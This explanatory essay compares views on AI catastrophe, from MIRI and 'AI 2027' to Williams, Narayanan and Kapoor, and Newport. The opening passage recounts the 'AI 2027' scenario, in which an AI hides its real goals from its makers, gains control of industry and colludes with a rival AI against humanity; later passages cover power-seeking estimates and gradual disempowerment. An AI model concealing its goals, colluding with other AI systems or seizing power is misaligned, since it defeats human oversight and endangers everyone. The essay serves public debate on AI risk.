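"AI 2027" partly answers this, because its AI avoids a fight until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people let it build whatever it likes. By the time it attacks, it has learned a great deal of biology from legitimate research and controls much of the world's industry. Rival AI systems don't protect people either, because the American and Chinese AIs have made a deal at humanity's expense and jointly created Consensus-1.

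For this to happen, the AI's makers must fail for a long time to detect its real goals, governments must hand over control they could have kept, and the rival AIs must find it better to deal with each other than to expose each other to humans. The last condition is far from obvious, because two AIs with different wrong goals are also competitors, and either might gain by reporting the other. But if both expected people to correct or replace them, they would share an interest in preventing that.

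Pinker had complained about this kind of reasoning in a March 2023 comment, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He said that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning by adding "one dubious assumption after another". The complaint is fair for any single story, since each added assumption makes the whole chain less probable.

But these doubts don't have to reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability. He thought that even if misaligned AI systems sought power in ways that did enormous damage, there was only a 40 per cent chance that they would go on to disempower humanity. Multiplying all six probabilities still gave him about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised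 his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Other routes to disaster also add to the total risk, and a flaw in the story about Consensus-1 does not rule them out.

One such route involves no seizure of power. The notes to the first *AI Sessions* episode list *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, as further reading. The paper argues that people could gradually lose control of their future as AI takes over the work that now gives companies and governments a reason to care what people want. Doubts about a sudden takeover, or about whether machines would want power, do little to answer this argument.

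The dangers Williams named to Kustov also have more to do with society than with AI systems disobeying humans. He said he was "really worried" about many aspects of AI and mentioned the concentration of power, the economic impact and how people would cope. A government or company could use AI to concentrate power even if the AI had no goal of gaining power and only followed instructions.

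## What Williams grants, and where he stands among advocates and sceptics

Williams wrote *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* partly to warn people who share his doubts. He argues that responsible scepticism has limits, and that pointing them out is "in some ways more important" than reviewing the reasons for scepticism. First, he knows of no knockdown argument against the superintelligence perspective, so sceptics must allow that it might be true, and he thinks this should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". Second, even the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale of the predicted change. They don't refute its direction, which he says has "huge importance".

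### Why the direction matters

Somebody could share all of Williams's doubts about speed and still accept the rest of MIRI's argument, because a delay doesn't remove the danger. If superintelligence arrives in 2045 instead of 2029, people will still have to work out what it would aim at and whether anyone could stop it.

People who doubt the scale of AI progress can agree about its direction and still expect no takeover. If AI overtakes people at more and more tasks but never becomes powerful enough to overcome organised human resistance, a violent takeover would fail whenever an AI attempted it. Williams's point therefore has more force against people who doubt only the speed. Even so, an AI too weak to defeat an army could put millions of people out of work or help a government watch its citizens, and the dangers Williams named to Kustov are of this sort.

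### From "might be true" to "should weigh heavily"

The lack of a knockdown argument against the superintelligence perspective is, by itself, little reason to take it seriously. Nobody has a knockdown argument against the claim that hostile aliens will arrive next year, and governments don't plan for that. With AI, though, there is positive evidence, which Williams accepts, that it is improving quickly and has begun to speed up its own development. The stakes also matter, since he writes that if the superintelligence perspective is true, it is "perhaps the most important truth in ...".

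How much a government should do also depends on what each measure costs. For illustration, suppose a catastrophe that would do 100 units of damage has a 10 per cent chance of happening. A measure certain to prevent it is worth up to 10 units. An office that tests new models for 1 unit would be well worth it if it worked. A worldwide halt to AI development that cost 50 units would be worth it only if the chance rose above 50 per cent or the damage above 500 units.

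Many people would put the loss from human extinction far above 500 because it includes every future generation, so they would think even a small chance of it justifies the halt. But if the loss is large enough, the same reasoning would justify almost anything on a one-in-a-billion chance. Williams's inference is most reliable when the probability is more than tiny and the measure requires fairly little sacrifice.

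Drastic measures could also backfire. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies based on the assumption that superintelligence will be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They expect the harms of normal AI to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. For example, letting only a few licensed companies control advanced AI might make a rogue system less likely but worsen inequality. Collective decisions should also take into account the possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

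Taking superintelligence seriously does not always lead to caution. The superintelligence perspective is a view about what AI will do and how soon, and is compatible with a very good outcome. Someone who accepts it might want to speed up AI development to get new cures sooner or to stay ahead of a rival country.

Forethought proposes preparations that fall well short of halting AI development. It recommends starting to build and test AI tools for reasoning, negotiation and advice on decisions, so that they are widely used before progress becomes very fast. It also wants governments to remove bureaucracy that makes advanced AI needlessly hard for them to use, and to begin designing institutions for new problems, including the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. Better advice for officials would be useful even if AI progressed slowly. The value of rules for property in space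 is much more speculative, though drafting some would take little effort.

### Four uncertain premises

MIRI's argument has four premises, and doubts about each of them add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives each premise a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the total is about 41 per cent. Somebody who finds every step more likely than not can therefore still think that catastrophe by this route is less likely than not.

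By the same arithmetic, a confident sceptic who puts the combined probability below 1 per cent must give the four premises an average probability of less than about 32 per cent. MIRI's research leadership, which puts it above 90 per cent, must give them an average of more than about 97 per cent. Someone who is unsure about all four premises will arrive at a figure far from both extremes.

People can easily make the total too low by counting one doubt twice. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely might picture a present-day chatbot when judging whether a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal, and so give that premise a low probability too. But they have to estimate this last probability assuming that the superintelligence exists and has the wrong goals, so their doubt about whether it will exist should lower only the first probability.

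A low total also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. If there is a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by some other route whenever the four-premise argument fails, the 6 per cent total rises to about 11 per cent, and the 41 per cent total to about 44 per cent. Other routes therefore raise the estimate most for people who find MIRI's argument weak.

Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, is one such route. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper that introduced the idea, appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (June 2026), a podcast episode partly about whether civilisation "stays in the driver's seat". The idea fits the gradual change that Williams expects, so agreeing with him about speed is no reason to dismiss it.

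### How the positions compare

| Position | Expected speed | View of catastrophe | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Possibly within a year or two; two decades would be a moderate surprise (MIRI, 2025) | The expected outcome with present methods | An international halt to work on superintelligence |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 in the "AI 2027" scenario (2025) | 70 per cent chance of at least catastrophic harm (2024) | More openness from AI companies (2024) |
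| Williams | Slower than advocates expect; transformation over several decades (2025) | Probability unknown | Unknown, beyond giving the advocates' view heavy weight |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects over decades | People keep control in the median outcome; no probability given | Resilience and less uncertainty, without drastic intervention |
| Newport | Current companies cannot build superintelligence | Expects more cyberattacks, not extinction | Intervention against reckless companies |

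### Safety advocates

Williams differs most clearly from the advocates on timing. In "AI 2027", an American company automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Williams expects a slower process, although he doesn't rule out AI that could do all mental work by 2030. Someone who believes "AI 2027" and someone who shares Williams's view could both think the next few years are dangerous but give very different odds of an existential catastrophe in that time.

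MIRI expects extinction, and Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent. His figure includes some disasters that humanity would survive, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate of the chance of extinction. Williams's remark about knockdown arguments concerns superintelligence and its effects on the world, and it doesn't imply a particular probability for either outcome.

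The advocates also differ on policy. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and campaigned for employees of AI companies to be free to warn the public about risks. Someone who thinks catastrophe is merely possible could easily support that freedom, since it has few downsides and would help the public find out who is right. The case for an international halt depends much more on extinction being likely.

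Some people who work full time on AI safety are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares and don't think catastrophe is the likely outcome. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects to see problems coming. He thinks researchers can already work by trial and error on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing systems more capable than themselves. He grants some risk that good behaviour will fail to carry over once an AI is powerful enough to take over. MIRI's "first critical try" refers to this same moment, but Shah has much more confidence than MIRI does that practice on weaker systems will prepare researchers for it.

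### AI as normal technology

Williams interviewed Narayanan in 2026 for a podcast episode on whether thinking machines can be a normal technology. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe AI now, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

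Their prediction rests on the different speeds at which a technology develops and spreads. New methods, such as large language models, make AI more capable. Companies then have to turn those methods into products, and people and organisations have to decide to use them. For example, a laboratory might take a month to develop a better way to read medical scans, but a company may need years to turn it into an approved product, and hospitals may need longer still to change how doctors work. AI that speeds up only the laboratory's work would not shorten the later delays.

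Narayanan applies this to recursive self-improvement. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes him as saying that, if it happened, it would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. Sceptics can therefore accept METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and still expect the world to change slowly. But a hospital can't stop a hacker from using a new method against its computers, even though it can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool.

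In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that readers drawn to their view by the disappointing launch of GPT-5 may not quite understand it. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that models would stop improving, so a spectacular model doesn't refute them either. The mathematical results that Williams cites are therefore weak evidence about how fast hospitals and schools will change.

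Besides disputing the speed of progress, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, people cannot be heading towards it, even slowly. This sits uneasily with Williams's claim that the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction of AI progress. The conflict is limited, because Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will become far more advanced than it is today and don't claim that progress will stop at the level they imagine. They disagree that control will pass to AI. In the future they describe, people remain in charge and spend a growing share of their work controlling it.

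A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions how normal such a future would be. It discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI "oracles" to which chief executives could hand most or all of the big decisions in running a company. The objection is partly about the word "normal", which Narayanan and Kapoor apply even to electricity, but it also concerns control. An executive who always follows the oracle's advice is still formally in charge, but the machine in effect makes the decisions. If companies that ignored their oracles lost out to competitors, people could lose much of their control without any AI disobeying an order, which would begin to look like gradual disempowerment.

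Williams and these two sceptics agree about much of what will probably happen, but he gives more weight to less likely outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Someone could accept their median and still give the superintelligence perspective a 10 per cent chance, and Williams wants that sort of possibility to count heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor think it neither necessary nor useful to plan for a world beyond the one they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have tried to predict computers. But they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, which would help a government find out which view is right. Their general answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, the ability of society to absorb shocks and recover from them.

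Williams is hard to place halfway between "AI 2027" and Narayanan and Kapoor, whose guide explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. One can average two predicted dates, but policies are harder to combine. An AI system that anybody can download helps defenders on one view and is an uncontrolled hazard on the other, so a law that half-restricted it might give neither side what it wanted. Narayanan opposes both a pause and a ban on open-source AI, but Williams's view about speed doesn't commit him to opposing either.

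Krier is the other AI policy thinker Williams interviewed in 2026 and names as a responsible sceptic. They discussed "foom", slang for a sudden explosion in AI's abilities, and p(doom), the probability a person assigns to catastrophe.

Williams is friendly towards both sides, and calling an opponent or an ally "responsible" is generous by the standards of this debate. Pinker, who is also on Williams's list, accepts that AI has real dangers but rejects the predictions of doom. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

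### Sceptics who reject more than the speed

Williams has less patience with people who deny what AI can already do. Williams links to three examples of what responsible scepticism avoids: the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", Noam Chomsky's 2023 *New York Times* article on ChatGPT, and Gary Marcus's 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A stochastic parrot combines words according to how often they occur together, without understanding them. That description is hard to reconcile with a system that helps to prove a famous conjecture, unless one thinks that manipulating patterns can achieve what we normally call understanding.

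The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the parrots paper, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend films and match photographs of faces, and she thinks lumping them together is part of the marketing. If she is right, the claim that "AI" is overtaking people at more and more tasks may treat unrelated successes as one trend.

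This is a good reason to distrust loose talk about AI progress, but it does little to weaken the evidence Williams relies on, much of which concerns one family of systems. Agents built on large language models complete longer software tasks than they used to, find security holes and write mathematical proofs, so their broad success isn't an illusion created by a vague word.

Some critics of AI also object to calling it normal. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education given the day after Williams's essay appeared, Watters (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label from the opposite side to the safety advocates. A college that wants AI out of its classrooms may dislike the prediction that AI will become as ordinary as electricity as much as a prediction of superintelligence.

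Newport is harder to place. He dismisses talk of superintelligence but expects AI in general to keep advancing. Like Bender, he objects to treating AI as one thing, and he points out that the systems that drive cars and predict protein structures owe little to language models. But he is worried about the companies pursuing superintelligence.

His main example is a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. By Newport's account, OpenAI wanted to do well on a hacking test, so it gave AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and let large numbers of them loose in a badly contained environment. He compares this with sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks the companies take such risks because they believe humanity's fate depends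 on who builds superintelligence first.

Newport therefore wants governments to intervene, even though he regards superintelligence as a fairy tale. Williams thinks governments should give weight to the possibility that it is coming soon, whereas Newport's argument depends only on the harm companies do by pursuing it. Newport wants these companies to build useful products and follow ordinary safety rules for research. He argues that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would leave most other AI research untouched.
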